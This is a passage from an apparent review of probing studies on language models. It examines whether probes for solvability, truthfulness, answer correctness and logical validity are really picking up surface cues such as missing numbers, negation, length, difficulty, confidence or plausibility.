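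| Model | Layer | AUROC, solvability | AUROC, model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16 | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 18 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 18 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 36 | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 36 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 0.814 | 0.884 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of whether a problem is solvable and its verbalization of that knowledge are separate directions, and that invented answers mainly reflect a change in verbalization. Part of their evidence is that warnings in the prompt affect the two probes differently. On unsolvable problems, they compared an ordinary prompt with prompts saying the problem might be, or very probably was, unsolvable. The verdict probe alone changed its prediction in 19% to 55% of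 cases, depending on the model and prompt, and the solvability probe alone changed in 7% to 18%.

A warning changes what the model writes but not the numbers or words in the problem, so a probe that detects traces of editing would also be stable. The timing of the signal is similarly ambiguous. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the solvability probe scored above chance from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly level after that. This could mean that the model detects the flaw early, or that the probe depends on a cue in the problem itself.

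The prompts may also have made the label detectable. Xiros and colleagues trained the probes on hidden states pooled across prompts. They used one of these prompts, which contained a warning about a contradiction or missing information, only on unsolvable problems. A probe could identify those examples by the warning alone. Unsolvable problems make up 78% of the benchmark but account for 81% of the solvability probe's training samples, which is consistent with the extra prompt being included.

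They also tested the directions by adding them to the hidden states while the model was responding. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, doing this at every token made the model decline many problems it could have solved. At high strengths, the rate rose from about 1% to between 60% and 80% for two of the three directions. Restricting the change to tokens that the solvability probe classed as unsolvable kept this rate low and still made the model decline more of the unsolvable problems. But the restriction only requires a probe that separates the two classes on this benchmark, which a detector of edits could also do. In Gemma and Llama, the interventions had no measurable effect on how often the models declined.

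Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated ReliableMath into French and Greek and repeated the probing on six models, again at layers 16, 18 or 36. They used each of two prompts with both solvable and unsolvable problems, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. Probes scored highest in English. In the four models with a statistically reliable gap between English and Greek, the gap was 2.8 to 7.9 AUROC points. A single probe trained on all the languages was never significantly worse than probes trained on one language, and was often slightly better.

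They infer that models encode solvability in a largely language-independent form. But the translations preserve every numerical value, so a number missing from the English problem is also missing from the French and Greek ones. A vague English word also stays vague in translation, and a multilingual model may represent both versions similarly. The result makes a purely English cue unlikely, but the models could still be encoding traces of the editing rather than solvability.

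This matters for their main conclusion, that most of the models are less "faithful" in English than in languages with less training data. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often the probe's prediction agrees with the model's written verdict. For Qwen3 4B, the two agreed in 69% of English cases and 73% of Greek ones. A disagreement counts as a belief that the model failed to express, but the model had no such belief if the probe detected an edit whose consequences the model did not detect.

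Neither study reports a classifier trained on the problem text, or a comparison with length or the number of numerals. The human check of the translations and the validation of the judge model address other sources of error.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, give somewhat better evidence that their probes don't rely on a cue in the problem. They trained the probes on activations from throughout the model's reasoning on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens up to a given point. In all five models, accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was mostly above 80%. The digits in a problem don't change during the reasoning, so accuracy would be less likely to rise if the probe detected only those digits.

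A different surface cue could explain the improvement. While reasoning about an unanswerable problem, a model often writes that the problem may lack information. In one response quoted by Liu and colleagues, the model repeatedly writes "wait" and returns to an undefined operation. A probe on these tokens could detect such phrases. This would still show that the model had identified the flaw, since it wrote about it, but an ordinary text classifier might find the phrases just as easily. Probes on generated reasoning therefore need a text baseline that is given the reasoning as well as the problem.

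### The missing-number cue

Nobody appears to have published a score for a classifier that uses only length or the number of numerals on UMWP, SUM or ReliableMath. A number removed during editing is therefore a plausible confound of unknown size. The closest thing to a measurement is the TF-IDF baseline that Kamiński and colleagues ran on UMWP and SUM, in the same study as their comparison of SelfAware and KUQ.

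On the mathematics and reading-comprehension datasets, TF-IDF scored 44 to 72 AUROC points below the probes on hidden states. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, TF-IDF scored at most 0.56 on UMWP. On SUM it reached only 0.24. These low scores don't rule out this surface cue, because TF-IDF is poorly suited to finding it.

In its basic form, TF-IDF gives each word in a text the weight

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

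and then rescales the whole list of weights to a fixed length. Every number is a separate word. The weight that a classifier learns for "25" has no effect on "40", and no feature stands for "a number occurs here". Kamiński and colleagues used at most 600 problems from each dataset, so many numbers would have occurred only once or twice in training. They ran the baseline in scikit-learn, a standard software library whose default settings ignore words of a single character. Under those settings, replacing "3 boxes" with "some boxes" adds a word but removes nothing, because the "3" was never counted.

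The rescaling also hides length. Writing out a problem twice doubles the count of every word, but after rescaling, the description is the same as before. Real edits don't change every word's count by the same factor, so some information about length survives, but a linear classifier can't easily use it.

The score of 0.24 on SUM has a further explanation. SUM contains an answerable and an unanswerable version of each problem. Kamiński and colleagues describe a split that balances the labels, but they don't mention keeping both versions of a problem on the same side. If the answerable version of the charity race problem is in the training set and the unanswerable one is in the test set, a name such as "Suzanne" may occur in training only with the label "answerable", so it counts as evidence for the wrong label at test time. Across many pairs, this pushes the AUROC below 0.5 and can hide any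 cue that the edits leave. An ungrouped split would have affected the probes on hidden states in the same way, yet they did far better, so they must have detected something that the edits have in common, whether that is unanswerability or a trace of the editing.

A better baseline would use a few surface features, such as the number of numerals, the number of words and whether the text contains a vague quantity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a similar baseline for factual questions, with the year, subject area, length and keywords as features. The paper treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats this baseline by more than the variation between test splits. It also describes the baseline as the control that probing studies most often omit.

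The missing-number cue could be weaker than the pens example suggests. In that example, nearly all answerable problems had at least two numerals and most unanswerable ones had fewer, but competition problems vary much more. Suppose the originals have anywhere from 2 to 10 numerals, all equally common, and every edit removes exactly one. The numeral count would then have an AUROC of only about 0.60, because it varies much more between problems than the edit changes it. On simple problems with two or three quantities each, the same edits would produce a much higher AUROC. A probe could also respond to the absence of a particular quantity, such as the distance in a race problem, which a simple count would not capture.

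Results on other datasets offer indirect evidence. Probes that Kamiński and colleagues trained on either SUM or UMWP scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other dataset in all six models. This shows that the signal isn't specific to competition problems or to edits by o3-mini. But both datasets use the same five kinds of edit, so cues such as a missing number or an added "some" would also transfer.

Transfer to reading comprehension is harder to attribute to missing numbers, because those questions are unanswerable when the passage lacks the answer, not when a quantity has been deleted from a calculation. Probes transferred between mathematics and reading comprehension with scores of 0.66 to 0.94 at one choice of layer, but some scores fell below 0.4 at another. At least some probes therefore seem to detect more than missing numbers, though how much more is unclear. A direct test would include edits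 that remove a number but leave the problem answerable, and edits that make it unanswerable but keep every number.

### Negation in TruthfulQA

Researchers have directly measured the surface cues for truthfulness. The current version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Subject matter therefore can't separate the classes, but the wording of an answer can still reveal whether it is correct, just as the wording of a comparison between two numbers can reveal whether it is true.

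Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, computed six features from each answer, without using the question: the number of negative words, whether the answer begins with one, the rate of hedging words, the total number of words, their average length and the proportion that are distinct. A logistic regression on these features, with both answers to a question always on the same side of the split, had an AUROC of 0.715 on the 790 pairs and classified 68.9% of answers correctly. Swapping the labels at random within pairs gave an average AUROC of 0.497.

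They then left out features to find which ones mattered.

| Features left out | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Number of negative words | 0.641 |
| Average word length | 0.690 |
| Hedging | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 0.709 |
| Negative word at the start | 0.714 |
| Proportion of distinct words | 0.718 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |

The number of negative words in the answer matters most. Whether the answer begins with a negative word adds almost nothing when the count is included, but removing both lowers the score more than removing the count alone. A few words account for most of the effect. "No" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and 0 incorrect ones.

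A question built on a misconception often has a denial as its true answer, such as that nothing in particular will happen, so this pattern isn't simply the result of careless writing. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation can be appropriate for this reason. But a rule of choosing denials requires no knowledge of the facts, and it fails whenever the misconception is itself a denial.

They found stronger cues in datasets where a language model wrote the false answers. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers averaging 2.3 words with invented ones averaging 11.2, and the six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its examples from HaluEval QA with their original labels, so those examples contain the same cue. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, the six features have an AUROC of 0.821, while word count alone has 0.710. A researcher who controlled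 only for length would therefore miss some of the cues in MedHallu.

### Removing the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean such datasets by deleting whole pairs. For each pair i, the procedure calculates

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δ_if|, counting only features f for which Δ_if has the same sign as the average difference

Here Δ_if is the difference in feature f between the correct and the incorrect answer, in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight of that feature in the logistic regression. A pair scores high if its answers differ in the usual direction on the features the classifier relies on most. A typical high-scoring pair would have several negations in the correct answer and none in the incorrect one. The procedure deletes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes through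 the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUROC back over the limit.

A limit of 0.53 kept 476 of the 790 pairs. The AUROC of the six features fell to 0.528 and their accuracy to 52.2%. On random subsets of the same size, the AUROC stayed at 0.715. The ranking of 14 language models on the smaller set correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full benchmark, toward the lower end of the range for random subsets.

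The procedure selects pairs to lower the score of a classifier that uses these six features, so a classifier with other features could still find differences. Pruning also changes what the benchmark covers. It kept 78 of 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics. If denials are often the right answer to questions about superstitions, removing the cue also removes many of those questions.

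### What a classifier could use and what it did use

A probe trained on TruthfulQA could reach an AUROC of 0.715 using only negation, hedging and length. To find out whether a given probe uses these cues, researchers need examples in which the cues predict the wrong label.

Namjoo and colleagues built such a test. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style of a true one, with an opening negation, hedging and greater length, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. A second set of 131 pairs has answers in a natural style. They then trained logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine models, which is essentially probing, using either all of TruthfulQA or only the 476 pruned pairs. The table shows how often the classifier preferred the true answer in the new pairs, for five of the nine models and for a classifier given only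 the six features. Guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Reversed style, full training set | Reversed style, pruned training set | Natural style, full training set | Natural style, pruned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
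| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Six features only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

The Llama classifier chose the false answer in almost three quarters of the pairs with reversed style. A result this far below chance, like the AUROCs near zero for malicious prompts, means that the classifier was following a cue, here the style of the answers. Training on the pruned pairs raised its score to 45%, while training on random subsets of the same size left it at about 24%. The improvement therefore came from the choice of which pairs to remove, not from the smaller training set. Pruning produced a statistically significant gain on the reversed pairs in five of the nine models.

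The Qwen2.5 1.5B classifier was trained on the same leaky data, but it did about equally well on both styles, and pruning did not improve it. A leak of a given size can therefore distort a probe's results on one model and have little visible effect on another. However, none of the nine classifiers detected truth accurately. After training on the full benchmark, they ranked the true answer above the false one in only 53% to 68% of the natural-style pairs.

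## When length, difficulty or confidence predicts the right answer

Many probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, sometimes before the model has written it. To train them, researchers ask the model questions, grade its answers and use the grades as labels. Both classes therefore come from the same collection, and neither contains traces of editing, because nobody has to write false examples. But the incorrect answers come disproportionately from hard questions.

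On harder mathematics problems, a model makes more mistakes, writes longer solutions and gives lower probabilities to the words it chooses. Length and low confidence therefore accompany errors even when neither causes them. If a model nearly always solves problems like the pens example and usually fails at olympiad geometry, a probe that detects geometry will be good at predicting whether the model's answers are correct.

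### Length as a detector of wrong answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares answer length with several published methods for detecting hallucinations (false answers). Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three factual datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Two of the methods, semantic entropy and Eigenscore, use ten sampled answers to each question. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how much their hidden states differ. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

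| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On Mistral, the length of a single answer predicts whether it is right as well as Eigenscore does. Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may mostly measure length even though it is computed from the hidden states. Semantic entropy correlates less with length (0.44 and 0.63) and beats every length measure on both models. Wrong answers may also run longer for reasons besides difficulty. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to more.

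Sometimes the grading favors short answers. Earlier work often graded answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens fell below that threshold whether or not they were right. With no example answers in the prompt, Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.873 on one dataset with ROUGE-L labels and 0.669 with the judge's labels. A limit on answer length can have the same effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. Under a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token limit would partly learn to predict which solutions exceed the limit.

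Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided both problems by checking the final answer for an exact match and allowing 32,768 tokens. Eight models each answered the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 eight times. Ranking the answers from shortest to longest predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929, depending on the model, which would be hard for many probes to beat.

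A feature that seems more meaningful can also be a proxy for length. For Qwen3 8B, the number of hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi subtracted the part of this count that length predicts, the AUROC was 0.474, about chance, so the count added nothing to length as a predictor. But the subtraction may have removed some real signal, because uncertainty about a solution may itself make the model write more.

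Length predicts correctness less well when it varies less. In Althoubi's multiple-choice benchmarks its AUROC was 0.521 to 0.798, compared with 0.757 to 0.965 in open-ended mathematics. Multiple choice also limits every other predictor, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of four-option science questions right, which gives K = 18.1%. On this assumption, no signal from the model can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, and the highest possible AUROC is about 0.735. A modest AUROC on multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about what it knows.

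### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Finding where a long solution goes wrong seems to require more than recognizing a hard problem. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on incorrect solutions by Qwen3 4B and 8B to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from points along each solution and measured how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which this rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution.

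They compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

Here f is a constant fitted on other problems. If f is 0.7, the rule picks step 14 of a 21-step solution. The rule works because failures tend to come late, with the median failure 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

On the 4B model, a probe trained to find the failing step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule. It didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, which suggests that the probes do pick up a little besides length. On the 8B model, a different kind of probe scored 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, and the rule scored 50.3%. The hidden states may still contain the location of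 the failure, because the labels are noisy (they rest on 4 to 16 restarts per point) and the probes sometimes read a token from an earlier step than intended.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer is correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance, although adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. When they removed what length, difficulty, the source of the problem and the form of the answer could predict, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, a loss of a little over a quarter of its margin over chance.

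The errors this probe missed don't fit a pure difficulty detector. On the 8B model, it rated the answer as probably correct in 80% of failures where the model almost never succeeded from any point, including the start, but in only 47% of failures where success remained possible throughout. A detector of hard problems should catch the first group more easily. Perhaps the probe was tracking confidence, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Althoubi found that such repetition is common. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, two of its wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem agreed 51% of the time, compared with 38% when it answered without reasoning.

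### Comparing answers to the same question

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of how difficulty alone can produce a high score. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A predictor assigns 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second.

Pairing each of the 10 correct answers with each of the 10 incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the incorrect answer scores higher in one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. For either question alone, however, it is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same score. The predictor reaches 0.90 only by scoring every answer to the easier question above every answer to the harder one.

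Researchers distinguish comparisons across questions from comparisons within a question. The usual AUROC pools the answers to all questions, so a probe can score well by recognizing easy questions. A within-question AUROC compares each correct answer only with incorrect answers to the same question, then averages over questions. Difficulty is the same for both answers in each pair, so it can't raise the score.

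Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, computed from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, on five models answering competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model, every measure was better at identifying the questions the model usually gets right than at telling its correct answers to a given question from its incorrect ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores for comparing answers to the same question were near chance. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

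Probes on hidden states show a similar gap. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a correctness probe's AUROC within questions was well above chance but lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well as the probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, instead removes difficulty from the probe's input. It subtracts from each attempt's activation vector the average over all attempts at the same problem, which cancels out whatever the attempts share, including the problem's difficulty.

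The most detailed test of this kind is in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which mainly studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then, because the probe could have checked that conclusion instead of predicting one.

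On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. A second set of 1,164 questions was used to test whether difficulty could explain this gap. For this set, the baseline also included facts about each question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps.

| Second set of questions | Across questions, AUROC | Within a question, correct answer scored higher |
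|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the hidden states did no better than the baseline. Adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the benefit is uncertain. Within questions, the baseline was close to chance, while the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Difficulty can't explain this result because both answers in a pair belong to the same question.

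Timing might explain the probe's preference for correct answers. The incorrect answer reached its conclusion first in 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs. The probe chose the correct answer in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. It may therefore have detected that the model was about to commit to an answer early, which tends to accompany mistakes on this task. A TF-IDF classifier reading the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, preferring the correct answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as a confound, but the answers can still differ in pace and wording.

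The result also has not yet held elsewhere. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics, and in 57% on a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

### Confidence in the next token

Confidence is harder to classify than length, because the model computes it. It is still a simpler explanation than a representation of correctness, and anyone who can see the output probabilities can measure it without a probe. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used only the first meaningful token of an answer. They took the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated

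confidence = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ p log p

First-token confidence equals 1 when a single candidate token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 candidates are equally likely. Across three models and two sets of factual questions, it predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that compares the meanings of ten further samples. It correlated only weakly with answer length (between −0.11 and −0.25), so it does not simply measure length. But each question had only one graded answer, so the AUROC compares answers to different questions, and differences in question difficulty can contribute to it.

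Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains when confidence is held constant. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, which is −log of the probability the model had given that token. Confidence was the highest probability the model gave to any token. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controls for confidence and the size of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

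These figures don't carry over directly to probes for correct answers. When the model's top candidate is the next token, the loss is by definition −log of the confidence, so the two must be closely related. But an answer can be wrong even when the model predicted each of its tokens with near certainty. In the study, the signal that remained after the controls varied greatly between models, with a correlation of 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. On other tasks, when Carmichael's probe flagged 20% of cases, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring confidence missed.

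The relationship between confidence and correctness can even reverse. Althoubi combined six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3 8B, the weight on the final answer's probability was positive when the model answered directly and negative when it reasoned first. By the end of a chain of reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer, so a high probability may reflect only how firmly it has settled. A probe that detects confidence could therefore predict correctness when the model answers directly but mislead when it reasons first.

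### Questions about recent events

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff are hard, so a correctness probe can succeed by detecting dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduces a benchmark, ConfabQA, that weakens this link by adding obscure questions about earlier events, which are also hard. Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 62% of the 143 well-known questions from before the cutoff, 33% of the 153 obscure ones from before it, and 19% of the 488 from after it.

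The table compares the accuracy of probes on Qwen3 1.7B with the accuracy of the best of four classifiers that use features of the question. One of the four also uses the benchmark's category for each question.

| Questions | Most common label | Question features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

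Question features explain nearly all of the probe's advantage over always choosing the most common label. That advantage looks impressive, especially on the older questions, where dates of recent events can't help the probe. On the obscure questions, the features do slightly better than the probe, but all the differences between the two are within the variation between test splits.

On two larger collections of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the question features by 25 and 21 percentage points, while probes on Qwen3 1.7B beat them by 4 and 10. A larger Qwen model did about as well as the smaller one on PopQA, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Llama also refuses more questions, but most of its advantage remained after the refusals were removed.

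This is good evidence that Llama's hidden states contain information that simple text features miss. Difficulty could still explain the result, because the question features for PopQA and TriviaQA include no direct measure of how well known a person or event is. The probe also reads the hidden state before the model writes its first token, so different answers to the same question would all get the same score. It can estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, but it can't distinguish correct answers to that question from incorrect ones.

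### When difficulty is useful

This may not matter to someone building a detector. A system that sends hard questions to a person or a stronger model is useful even if it can't judge individual answers. Difficulty for a particular model is also worth knowing, since it depends on what that model has learned. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use certainty early in a response to decide how many more answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the vote among them. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy and generated 82% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 answers to every question, which reached 78.7%. Most of that saving came from recognizing which questions needed fewer attempts.

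The same signal helps much less in choosing among answers to one question. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and method for weighting votes by confidence or similar signals. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Votes are an imperfect test of a signal, though. Zhou and colleagues point out that one correct answer with a weight of 2 loses to four matching wrong answers with a weight of 1 each, even though the weights rank the correct answer first.

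A shortcut can also stop working when the questions change. Althoubi found that the AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks, a larger drop than for any other signal in most models. A practical detector therefore needs testing on the questions it will be used for, alongside a rule based on length or confidence that might work as well with less computation.

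A probe's usefulness doesn't support the stronger claim that the model represents whether its answer is correct. A model could represent a question as hard, or as one it usually gets right, without having information about whether this particular answer is correct. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, with length, confidence and time of commitment held constant. The looped-model experiment did compare answers to the same question, but its probe was at chance in pairs where the model did not commit to the incorrect answer sooner than to the correct one.

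## When another property varies with truth or validity

Length, wording and confidence are usually simpler than the concept being probed for, but some confounds are just as abstract. For example, if most valid arguments in a dataset have true conclusions, a probe can score well on validity by detecting truth. Truth can also vary with whether a sentence contains a negation, how likely the model was to write it, and whether it obeys an instruction.

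These correlations can also exist inside the model. A model can treat plausible arguments as valid even when plausibility and validity vary independently in the researcher's data.

### Validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a crossed design, in which valid and invalid arguments have true conclusions about equally often. Their dataset contains 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. It covers all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. Of these, 27 allow a valid conclusion, so about 42% of the arguments are valid. Half of the conclusions are true.

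The table gives an example of each kind of argument and Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on that kind, both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing first.

| Argument | Valid | Conclusion true | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | Yes | Yes | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | Yes | No | 60.9% | 93.1% |
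| No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | No | Yes | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | No | No | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The model was almost always right when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the correct verdict, and much less often when it pointed the other way. Bertolazzi and colleagues summarize this difference as the content effect:

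content effect = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

Here A(valid, true) is the accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions, and so on. For direct answers, this gives ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. With reasoning, the same calculation gives about 0.095, which the paper's main results list as 0.096. A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were true would score 1, and a model whose accuracy didn't depend on whether the conclusions were true would score 0. All ten models in the study had a positive content effect when they answered directly, ranging from 0.063 to 0.418.

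Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the two concepts in the hidden states. They took the hidden state at the last token before the model's answer and subtracted the mean for arguments the model called invalid from the mean for those it called valid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, from single statements that the model called true or false. To compare the directions, they used cosine similarity:

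cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the two models with the fullest reported results, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64, although the paper's text gives 0.48 as the lower end. The average covers only the layers where adding or subtracting a direction changed more than 75% of the model's answers. Two control directions had similarities to the validity direction of 0.10 to 0.13 and −0.12 to −0.17.

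Each direction also changed answers on the other task. In nine of the ten models, the plausibility direction reversed more than 75% of validity judgments, or the validity direction reversed more than 75% of truth judgments, in at least one layer. In Qwen3 4B, the figure was about half. These interventions show that the overlap can affect the models' answers, though what else they can establish is a separate question.

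### Whether a shared "yes" explains the overlap

"Valid" and "true" both express approval of a text, and the hidden states come from just before the model writes one of those words. If the model has a general direction for approval, the validity and plausibility directions would both contain it. They would then overlap, and each could reverse the model's answers on the other task, even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately.

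The control tasks rule out some related explanations. One asks whether a term is broader or narrower than another, using the same categories as the syllogisms, and the other asks whether a request is harmful or harmless. Their low similarities to validity show that two directions don't overlap merely because both tasks have two possible answers or share vocabulary and a prompt format. But calling a term "broader" or a request "harmless" doesn't express agreement with a text, so the controls don't rule out that the validity and plausibility directions overlap because both reflect agreement. Asking whether each argument is flawed would test this more directly. If the overlap came from agreement, the direction for "flawed" should resemble the direction for "true". If it came from validity and plausibility themselves, those two directions should point away from each other.

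The labels are another possible source of overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's answers to study what the model treats as valid. This partly undoes the crossed design. At the accuracies in the table, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 32B called valid in its direct answers would have true conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. The validity direction would therefore include some of the difference between true and false conclusions.

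The same sorting complicates a finding about the content effect. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues see this as evidence that overlapping representations lead models to confuse the concepts. But the content effect could itself explain part of the relationship, because a larger effect makes the two classes differ more in plausibility.

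When models reason first, their answers are mostly correct, so sorting by answers gives nearly the same classes as sorting by actual validity. The similarity did not differ significantly with and without reasoning (p = 0.625), so the sorting probably isn't its main source. But this also weakens the explanation that the similarity causes the content effect, because the effect shrank sharply with reasoning while the similarity remained. A general "yes" would predict a stable similarity, but it would not by itself explain why, within each condition, models with greater similarity tended to have larger content effects.

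Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the mean hidden state across all plausibility prompts from the mean across all validity prompts, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the hidden state while the model judged validity. They chose the layer based on the effect on accuracy and bias. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5 32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3 14B. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model still made almost as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true.

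### Truth probes and the word "not"

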